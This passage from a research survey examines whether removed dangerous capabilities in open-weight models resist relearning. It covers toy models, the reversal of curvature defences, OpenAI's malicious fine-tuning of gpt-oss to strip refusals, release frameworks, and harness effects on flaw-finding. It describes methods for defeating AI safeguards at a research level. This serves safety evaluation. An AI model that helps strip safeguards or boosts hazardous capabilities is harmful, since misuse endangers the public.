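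Suppose there are three safe examples and the coin gave +1. If the harmful example comes last, the safe ones leave θ at 0 and the final step moves it to 0.5. If it comes first, θ moves to 0.5 and the safe examples then reduce it to 0.25, 0.125 and finally 0.0625. If the coin had given −1, θ would have ended at −0.5 or −0.0625. The sign of θ shows the result of the toss in either order, so θ holds the full bit.

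Someone fine-tunes the model on the harmful example, again with a step size of 0.5, until the error is 0.01 or less. Each step halves the distance to the answer, which divides the error by four.

| Harmful example | Weight at release | Information about Y | Error at release | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen last | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.125 | 0.031 | **0.008** | – |
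| Seen first | 0.0625 | 1 bit | 0.439 | 0.110 | 0.027 | **0.007** |
| Never seen | 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | **0.008** |

The first two models hold the same information, but one takes two steps and the other three. The model that never saw the example holds none and takes no longer than the second. The number of steps here depends on how far the weight starts from the answer. Language models with 160 million weights roughly followed the pattern this toy example suggests. They tended to relearn the target material faster when it had appeared later in training. Rosati and colleagues did not measure how much information those models held.

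Two models that start with identical outputs can also learn at different speeds. For example, a model that computes a × b × x returns x both with a = 1 and b = 1 and with a = 10 and b = 0.1. Training changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so a small step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so the second learns about 50 times as fast at the same small step size.

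Large networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale, and rewriting their weights in an equivalent form takes very little computing. The rewriting is reversible, so it doesn't change the mutual information. A certificate based only on mutual information must therefore guarantee the same number of steps for every equivalent version, and that number can't exceed what the fastest version needs.

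### No information and one step to recover

Rosati and colleagues use another tiny model to show that a removed capability can be restored in a single training step. The model's input x is +1 or −1, its output is a × x, and its task is to repeat the input. The developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. An attacker can then make the model perfect with one training step of size 1, which moves a to 1. So a certificate based on information alone cannot guarantee more than one step of resistance if it covers this model and allows this attacker.

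A close relative of this model computes a × b × x and is released with a = 0. If b = 1, it recovers in one step, so its hitting time is 1. If b is also 0, neither weight receives any training signal, so gradient descent (plain training by small downhill steps) never changes them and the model never recovers. The hitting times differ even though both versions contain zero information.

A filtered language model is in a somewhat similar position to the model in this counterexample, though the counterexample may look like a trick because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to let it through. The filtered model has learned things from the permitted text that make a neighbouring subject much easier to pick up, just as Marosi and Antal's chess models had learned most of what they needed to judge checks without ever seeing one. One counterexample is enough to disprove a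 universal guarantee, but it is little evidence of how slowly a typical filtered model relearns.

Experiments on small networks also show that relearning speed doesn't reliably indicate how much information a model has retained. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model to sort news articles and then made it unlearn two of the four categories. It needed an average of 252 steps to relearn them, while a copy that had never been trained on the news articles needed 75. The comparison isn't clean, because the second copy was also much worse at the other categories. Rewriting the weights of one unlearned model in an equivalent form cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

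*UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a category with generators retrained without it, after giving both the same brief relearning. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the unlearned models produced 1.3 to 1.5 times as much of the forgotten category as the retrained model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they produced less of it than the retrained model, so a model that has unlearned a category can relearn it more slowly than one that was never taught it.

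A secret can return after one step of retraining even if it had been removed, as the example of the model that repeats its input shows. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret came back after one to three steps of direct retraining, depending on which part of the model the unlearning had edited, and argues that a secret which returns in one step "was not removed". That conclusion is probably right in this case, but only because a separate test could still recover the secret from the edited model's internal activity.

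Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues built a series of models that all held zero information about the task at release. The fastest typically reached 70% accuracy after one training step, another took about 300, and several didn't get there within 500. For all but one of the models, a different step size would have reproduced the fastest model's progress exactly, so their apparent resistance came from limiting the attacker to one step size.

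### The Deep Ignorance models again

The most contentious part of the October paper applies this argument to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose strictest filter had withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,172 questions from the WMDP biology test, in 293 updates each. They also rewrote both models in equivalent forms, so that the filtered one learns faster and the unfiltered one more slowly. They tested what the models had learned on 100 questions kept out of training, and ran each condition three times with the questions in a different order.

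| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, speeding up the filtered model removed its resistance completely. Slowing the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one, even though nobody had removed anything from its training data. Early in the paper, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Later they limit the conclusion to the runs and budget they tested, which is much closer to what the experiment supports.

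The held-out questions measure a capability better than the training questions, which a model can partly memorise. The filtered model stayed behind on the held-out questions, although speeding it up narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6. With only 100 questions, each score is uncertain by about 5 points, so the remaining gap could be much larger than 6 or close to zero. The test also seems to include the questions that a model can get right by picking the longest answer, a method that gets 46% on the full set. The filtered model as released and the slowed unfiltered model both ended slightly below 46%, so neither had shown much knowledge of biology.

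The paper also doesn't compare the fastest-learning filtered model with the fastest-learning unfiltered one. That would be the fairest comparison, because the paper argues that a guarantee must hold for the fastest equivalent version of a model. Rosati and colleagues tested only the four conditions in the table, none of which sped up the unfiltered model. If that model can also be made to learn faster, the gap may widen again. Slowing it down shows that a developer could fake resistance, but an attacker could undo the slowing just as easily.

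Glarou and Jaggi made a fairer comparison in their tests of DETER. They chose the fastest learning rate separately for each model, including the plain filtered baseline, before comparing how much fine-tuning each needed. But they did not try rewriting the weights, so the same question applies to DETER's 20-fold advantage over filtering.

An earlier test gives some support to filtering. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten protected models on biology questions at several step sizes. At the step size that worked best for the attacker, nine versions of Llama treated with unlearning and similar methods reached 60% accuracy after 20 to 66 steps on average, while the filtered Deep Ignorance model took 126 steps. That is still very few, and part of the gap may exist because Deep Ignorance is a different and probably weaker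 model than Llama.

Neither re-test repeats the original experiment, which trained on 305 million tokens of scientific papers instead of quiz questions. The mathematics of rewriting the weights is exact only for plain gradient descent, so other training algorithms need their own analysis. The Deep Ignorance team doesn't appear to have published a reply. For now, the re-tests are good evidence that the size of the filter's advantage depends on how the attacker prepares the weights, but only weak evidence that the advantage is zero.

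### Guarantees from curvature

If information can't supply a guarantee, the shape of the error landscape might. Where the ground curves sharply, a long training step overshoots, so training has to take short ones. For well-behaved landscapes, the best method that uses only the slope can be sure of coming within ε of the lowest error after about

√(2 × L × distance² / ε)

steps, where L is the sharpest curvature and the distance is how far the weights have to travel. Raising L a million-fold raises this number a thousand-fold. The formula describes the worst case, so a high L doesn't by itself rule out a quicker run.

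*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a related quantity, the condition number, which is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. When the ratio is large, a step short enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress in the gentle ones. The paper defines an immunized model in these terms, as one that is hard to fine-tune on a harmful task but still useful for others. The analysis covers linear models, which are far simpler than language models, though the method also worked in experiments on deep networks.

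The February paper on convergence rates went further with a method called SpecDef, which rewrites some of a model's layers so that the outputs stay the same but the curvature of the loss becomes enormous. Training steps are then either too small to have any effect or large enough to wreck the model. At high enough settings, every fine-tuning run on an unlearned Llama with 8 billion weights wrecked the model before it relearned the biology. SpecDef itself changed the model's MMLU score by less than one point before fine-tuning. The method also blocks fine-tuning for harmless purposes, which is a serious drawback for anyone releasing open weights.

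The same paper then proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this. If the defence has raised the largest stretching factor in the weights to M, an attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times as large. If M is one million, the factor falls to 1,000 when the model doubles in size and to 100 when it triples. In a test on a small model, making the defence 100 times stronger only raised the number of parameters the attacker needed from about 4 times the original to about 10 times.

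The proof covers any method that slows training by raising curvature, under fairly mild assumptions about the rest of the network. It does not cover methods such as RMU and TAR, which Rosati and colleagues found hardly changed these stretching factors. They conclude that methods that raise curvature can prevent accidental damage to safeguards and deter people with little computing power, but can't stop a well-funded attacker. The same group followed up in July 2026 with a paper on controlling curvature for particular kinds of data, with guarantees that again depend on assumptions about the attack.

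*Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes instead that an added layer can block every harmful example before it produces any training signal. The protection can last as long as the layer blocks them all, and it fails when some get through. Harmless fine-tuning moved the boundary between safe and harmful examples but did not erase it.

### What the proof leaves open

The October result rules out certificates that depend on information alone, but not those that also include a limit on how much an attacker can achieve with each step. If no permitted step could lower the error by more than 0.001, and the error had to fall by 0.5, recovery would take at least 500 steps. This limit must hold for all weights the attacker might reach, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues' bound for gradient sealing covers only one small step from the released weights. Rosati and colleagues derive a formula for how many steps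 are enough for recovery under certain conditions, but a guarantee requires the number below which recovery is impossible.

Measuring the information in a model's representations is still useful when its weights stay private. If the model's internal representation of a question contains no information about the answer, no further processing of that representation can extract it. This holds as long as users can't train the model, so a developer who offers only an API without fine-tuning doesn't need a theorem about training steps. But the condition is strong, and nobody has shown that a large language model meets it for a dangerous subject.

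Even a successful proof about an open-weight model would cover only the attackers included in its assumptions. Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone with the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill one. Someone who finds a certified model too slow to retrain can also start from a different open model, so certification cannot make the removed capability harder to obtain than it would be to teach it to the best uncertified model.

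## Developers' worst-case training tests before release

A developer that can't prove a capability will stay removed can still attack its own model before publishing the weights. Its staff train the most dangerous version they can, measure what it can do, and decide whether to release the original as though they were releasing the dangerous version. They usually know the model better than any outsider and have better training tools, so their result is a reasonable guide to what an outsider might achieve.

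Testing only the release version of a model can badly understate what it could do after further training. In 2025, OpenAI gave its open-weight model gpt-oss long written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added training in biology, the model outscored human experts, who got about 20%.

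A test like this measures only how capable the model is after the training, which is what someone deciding on a release most needs to know. It doesn't require a full model for comparison, so it doesn't show what fraction of the lost capability the training recovered.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is at least ten thousand times the $79 that Maiwald and colleagues needed to undo the filter on their largest protein model.

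The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They skipped AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far below a worrying level.

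For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while answering a mix of public and in-house questions. Assembling some of those questions takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the test simulated a more capable attacker than the amateurs OpenAI worries about most in biology.

OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of its closed model o3 that didn't refuse. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was presumably below High too.

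| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
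| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing experiments from experts' unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

For the last test, which was new, biologists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used and that nobody could find online, then described what happens when a particular step goes wrong. Gpt-oss beat the other open models on this test even before the extra training.

OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The study's abstract describes gpt-oss as weaker than o3, which fits the internal tests but not these external ones. A model level with o3 would still be below High, but by a smaller margin. The external tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late.

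Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability available in open models, without significantly advancing it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Why the hacking scores hardly moved

The researchers trained the model in hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. These came from school and college competitions and an uncategorised set, and the researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on those rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested models on five emulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, and no model, including o3, got through any of them without hints.

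One reason is that gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises, while most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The browser also helped little with hacking. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. It usually failed because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or dropped promising approaches too early. OpenAI's ordinary training had already worked on these weaknesses, which had little to do with security knowledge.

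Other methods did no better. Training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 did not improve the scores, and having the model choose among several possible next steps improved them only slightly.

Trying again is more promising in hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker could feasibly make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

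Biology often has no such immediate check, so the researchers tried voting. Several copies of the model answered each multiple-choice question independently, and the most common answer counted. Adding more copies didn't improve the score on Tacit Knowledge, the test where they tried it. Voting can cancel out random slips but not mistakes that most of the copies make.

### Half the biology data

OpenAI had already weakened gpt-oss mildly by filtering hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of its pretraining data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests. Gpt-oss then did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability,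 so the halving had no visible effect.

This is probably the negative result that O'Brien found hard to reconcile with his own success. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because halving the data is a much weaker intervention than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. If a fact appears in twenty documents, a model trained on ten of them can still learn it. The comparison was also loose, since gpt-oss and o4-mini presumably differ in more than their biology data.

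Wallace and colleagues inferred that, since halving the datasets weakened the model so little, an attacker might not gain much quickly by restoring the missing half. That is reasonable for those datasets, but it doesn't cover the documents that the hazard filter removed altogether. They list restoring those documents among the steps that might have made their model more dangerous, but they did not try it.

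### A floor, measured once

Despite its name, a worst-case test gives only a lower bound on what training can get out of a model's weights, because another team might get more than the skilled team that ran the test. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from more complex scaffolding.

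OpenAI's estimate is still far more informative than a test of the release version. In August 2025, few attackers had OpenAI's training methods and millions of dollars to spend on somebody else's model, so this lower bound was probably not far below what most attackers could have reached.

That judgement will become outdated, because the weights stay available while training methods improve. The four models used for comparison in OpenAI's study are already dated. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it compared Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, but not with any of those four.

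OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss adds little to what other open models offer is now more likely to hold, because much stronger open models are available. But attackers can now use the methods of late 2026, which weakens OpenAI's other conclusion, that nobody can push gpt-oss past the High level.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it wanted to release the model and a half-hearted attack would have made the release look safer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model resisted training or was just trained poorly. SecureBio helped test the finished model, but OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself. There are some signs that OpenAI made a serious attempt, such as the substantial rise in several biology scores and the publication of a test on which gpt-oss clearly led its open rivals. Neither would convince someone who distrusted the company. Results from an independent team with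 the same access and budget could be more convincing.

### The rivals did not get the same training

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and then compared it with open models that had received no such training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimate the other models' "true worst-case capabilities", and say they lacked the capacity to train every comparison model.

Leaving the rival models without fine-tuning seems at first to make the test stricter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gpt-oss scores 50 on some test after fine-tuning and a rival scores 47 without it. Gpt-oss seems to add 3 points to what is publicly available. But if the same training would raise the rival to 52, gpt-oss adds nothing, and OpenAI has overstated the marginal risk of its release.

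But the 50 is only a lower bound. If a better attacker could raise gpt-oss to 60 but the rival only to 52, the release would add 8 points and the test would have understated its effect. The comparison therefore errs on the side of caution only if OpenAI's training brought gpt-oss close to the highest score anyone could get from it. Wallace and colleagues mention that some models may be easier to fine-tune than others. That would also affect the comparison, and their scores don't measure it.

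The researchers made two partial corrections. They compared gpt-oss with the other open models, all in their release versions and without browsing, and on most tests at least one rival scored at or near its level. They also included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently runs on DeepSeek R1 with web search, to estimate what a browser would add to an open model. Neither comparison shows how dangerous the rivals would be if someone tried hard to make them dangerous. A government that wanted to know what malicious users could already do with open models would need that information more than an estimate of the marginal risk from one release.

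### Inkling and other releases in 2026

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes a related test of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company sells a fine-tuning service and, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, presents Inkling as a base for customisation, not as the strongest model available. It intends customers to change the model, so testing the unchanged version would be even less informative than usual.

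Thinking Machines tested the models internally and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company then fine-tuned versions that would comply with harmful requests and ran its own tests on them in the same fields. It found that these versions gave attackers no new help and performed comparably to existing open models.

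Thinking Machines describes only the first half of OpenAI's procedure, training the models to stop refusing, and no further training to make them better at biology or hacking. That further training may make only a modest difference, given how much of OpenAI's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Still, the result shows only what Inkling can do once it stops refusing, and a determined attacker would go on to teach it more. The company also reports its conclusions without the scores, so readers can't judge how close the models came to the level of concern.

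Thinking Machines considers it important, but not sufficient for release, to find that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities. It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility or ease of customisation would make existing capabilities easier to misuse. Its later *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes fine-tuning as a direct way to measure whether data filtering reduces hazardous capability. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini could not show whether filtering does so, because it varied the amount of biology data by only about half.

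One company's test doesn't show how common the practice is. The documentation for Ergo, the Kimi K3 series, Nvidia's Nemotron models and OpenAI's newer open models would need to be checked before counting any of them as tested or untested. OpenAI cites the 2025 study in the technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers built from gpt-oss, but a citation alone doesn't establish that the company repeated the test on them.

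A general safety policy is not enough either. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as guiding someone through the development of a biological weapon, and commits the company to applying safeguards when a model crosses one. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to a closed model, whose safeguards Amazon can keep on its own servers. Ergo's safeguards would have to survive retraining by people running it on their own computers, so a pass for the release version would be much weaker evidence of safety.

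### What the November 2026 framework asks for

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, proposed making these tests standard. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". This guidance, which is not legally binding, covers open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the best models anywhere.

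Developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it after release. The framework distinguishes four kinds of user:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and do not change the weights
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build systems around it
- well-resourced actors, whose data, money and computing power are comparable to the developer's own.

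The groups matter most in combination, because once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it. If recovery costs, say, a million dollars, only the first attacker has to pay that, provided that attacker is willing to share the model.

OpenAI's imagined attacker seems to fall between the third group and the fourth, with plenty of money and skill but no ability to build a comparable model. A developer following the framework closely would therefore have to assume a somewhat more capable attacker than OpenAI did and consider more ways of altering a model, including editing its weights directly, merging it with other models and distilling it. Auditors should get full access to the weights and the model's internal states. If the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially, the developer should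 retest whatever the change affects.

Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what attackers could extract. That holds only if the people running the simulation are at least as good as every later attacker. The framework sets no minimum budget, duration or skill level for the test, so a developer could satisfy the wording with a weekend of fine-tuning. Requiring developers to report how much computing and specialist data they used would make the results easier to compare.

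The results help place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds lower than for closed models, because the developer can't monitor use or withdraw access once the weights are public. They leave the exact thresholds to an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and how well society could cope with misuse.

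Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It is unclear from the account whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning. Staging at least leaves time for it before the weights are published, which can't be undone. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework can only recommend measures for parties other than the developer, such as the platforms that host copies.

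## Strength added by scaffolding, tools and retrieval

Part of the improvement in biology that OpenAI got from gpt-oss came from a web browser, which anyone can attach to a model without training it. Such scaffolding needs only an ordinary API, and it can make a weakened model more capable even if nobody has managed to fine-tune it.

A language model by itself turns one text into another. Scaffolding, which many recent papers call a harness, puts that step inside a program. The program gives the model a task and a list of commands it may use, runs whichever command the model writes, adds the result to the text and asks for the next command. The model can then run some code, read the error message and try again. Most harnesses add more:

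- **Retrieval** finds relevant documents and puts passages from them in the prompt, so the model can use facts that are missing from its weights.
- **Memory** saves notes outside the model, which can read only a limited amount of text at once.
- **Planning** splits a long task into steps, and the program may give each step to a separate copy of the model.
- **Repeated attempts** run the same task many times, with a checker to pick out the successes.

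### Ten tries at a 10% chance

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.35 = 0.65

A developer who tests one attempt would report a 10% success rate, while a user who keeps trying with the same model would have a 65% chance of success. The 65% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can tell which one worked.

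Attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way. If a model's 10% success rate is an average over ten problems, one it always solves and nine it never solves, it will still solve only one after ten attempts at each. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, describes a similar case in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked Claude Opus 4.6 eight times to find a known flaw in a file from the OpenBSD operating system, and the model missed it every time.

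Results on other tasks vary more between runs. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran each of 24 combinations of model and software twice on the same program. An average run found 68% to 91% of what the two runs found together. This figure would be 100% if both runs found the same things and 50% if they found nothing in common, so the second run helped, but far less than it would have if the runs were independent.

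Checking a model's work is easy when a computer can do it, such as by testing whether an input still crashes a program. Many laboratory questions have no such test, and voting among copies of gpt-oss did not make up for the lack of one. Having a model review its own work is a poor substitute. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its findings, and a later review judged 680 of the 1,232 explicitly rejected reports to be correct. Many of those 680 repeated a finding that the model had kept elsewhere, so rechecking lost about a tenth of the real flaws overall.

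More attempts and longer ones both use more computing. In simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of the computing used while the model ran improved results by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau.

### How large the gains are

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains on one scale. Their compute-equivalent gain is

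C′ / C

where C is the computing used to train the model and C′ is the computing that an unassisted model would need to match its improved score. Toolformer, a small model that its makers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Its gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5.

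Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, they apply to particular tests, and several of the methods involve fine-tuning as well as software.

More recent measurements differ on how much scaffolding matters. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a standard software engineering test by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with the best model in a minimal loop. The difference has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the test has become too easy.

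Several comparisons from 2026 found small differences in performance between scaffolds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* that these specialised coding tools did no better with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 than its default scaffolds. *Beyond Final Scores* tested three models in three scaffolds on 36 long AI research tasks. Each model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the models kept the same order. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

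Other studies found larger effects from scaffolding. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on the same coding test. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing and reading files. The largest gap, for Opus 4.7, was 28 points, or 14 if attempts interrupted by a software defect are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different browsing tool, so the planning structure may explain only part of the gap.

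Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores that do fit the prediction, ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the newer Opus 4 and 4.5. But those scores come from different sources, and a model that already solves three quarters of a test has less room to improve.

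Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies compared different things. Two competent general-purpose harnesses give similar results, but a harness built around one model's particular weaknesses can do much better than a basic one, as *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) showed with software repair.

Researchers had models fix published security flaws, and a program rebuilt the software and checked whether each flaw was gone. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the records of failed attempts on training problems and proposed changes to the instructions, tools and memory. The system kept a change only if it helped on separate problems. For comparison, the researchers trained the weights of two of the models on the same training problems. The table gives the share of 200 new flaws that each model repaired.

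| Model | Basic harness | Harness built for the model | Basic harness, after weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5% | 91.8% | Not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8% | 40.8% | 4.5% |

The models had failed for fairly mundane reasons. Gemma-4-31B kept repeating the same command until it ran out of steps, so its harness interrupted the loops and restarted it with a note on what it had learned. The smaller Gemma stopped too early, so its harness did not let it finish until a tool had confirmed the repair. GPT-OSS-120B damaged files while editing them, and improved with an editing tool in the format it expected.

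Weight training brought Gemma-4-31B to 77.7%, but it took 1,408 practice attempts, compared with 190 for the harness. The calls to Opus 5.5 cost about $22. Gemma gained only 6.5 points when it wrote its own harness, so access to a stronger model was important even though that model never helped with the test problems.

### Can public models already do what the restricted ones do?

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Some security researchers replied that public models in a refined harness could already do much of the same work. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that by June, when the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a large group of cybersecurity leaders was making that argument in an open letter. If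 they are right, withholding the full model achieves much less than it seems to.

The most widely cited evidence comes from Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company whose own AI system finds and fixes software flaws, and so has a commercial interest in the result. Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD, and gave eight cheaper models only the function containing each flaw and some background. All eight identified the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD one.

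This test measures whether a model can recognise a flaw that somebody has already located. Fort acknowledges that it does not show that models can find flaws unaided. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, adds that the OpenBSD prompt hinted at the kind of error. The models also often failed to distinguish repaired code from flawed code. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, three reported a flaw every time, and only GPT-OSS-120B was right in all three runs.

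Semgrep tested five models on the same two flaws, using a plain instruction. When given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 attempts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified at least part of each flaw every time they were given just the function. Even the whole-file test is easier than real discovery, because someone has already chosen the file.

But Semgrep's plain instruction is a very basic harness. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that writes a briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws and then reviews the findings several times. With this scanner, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in the whole file in three out of three runs and correctly reported no flaw in the repaired version. In Semgrep's test, it came close to finding the flaw in two of eight runs. The model and the flaw were the same, so the difference must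 come from the set-up and chance. However, Fort built the scanner after the flaw was public and tuned it to that general type of flaw.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a similar result for the OpenBSD flaw. Another company, Vidoc Security, used an open-source coding agent and got Opus 4.6 to reproduce the flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

Fort also ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of the cheapest models available. This run tested whether the scanner could find flaws unaided. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and people using coding assistants then checked the best 30 to 40. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. This and the other experiments cost under $100 in total. The results don't show that the scanner would find what Mythos finds, and Fort expects it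 to miss many complex flaws.

In tests that include Mythos itself, it tends to do better than other models. The essay on Mythos's capabilities cites the security company XBOW, which had models look for flaws in websites from their code alone and found Mythos substantially better than GPT-5.5. In ExploitBench, models start from known flaws in a browser component and try to build attacks. Mythos achieved the most serious outcome for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 for 1 or 2. ExploitBench doesn't measure how well models find flaws, but it does test whether they can build attacks, whereas Fort's experiments only asked them to reason about attacks.

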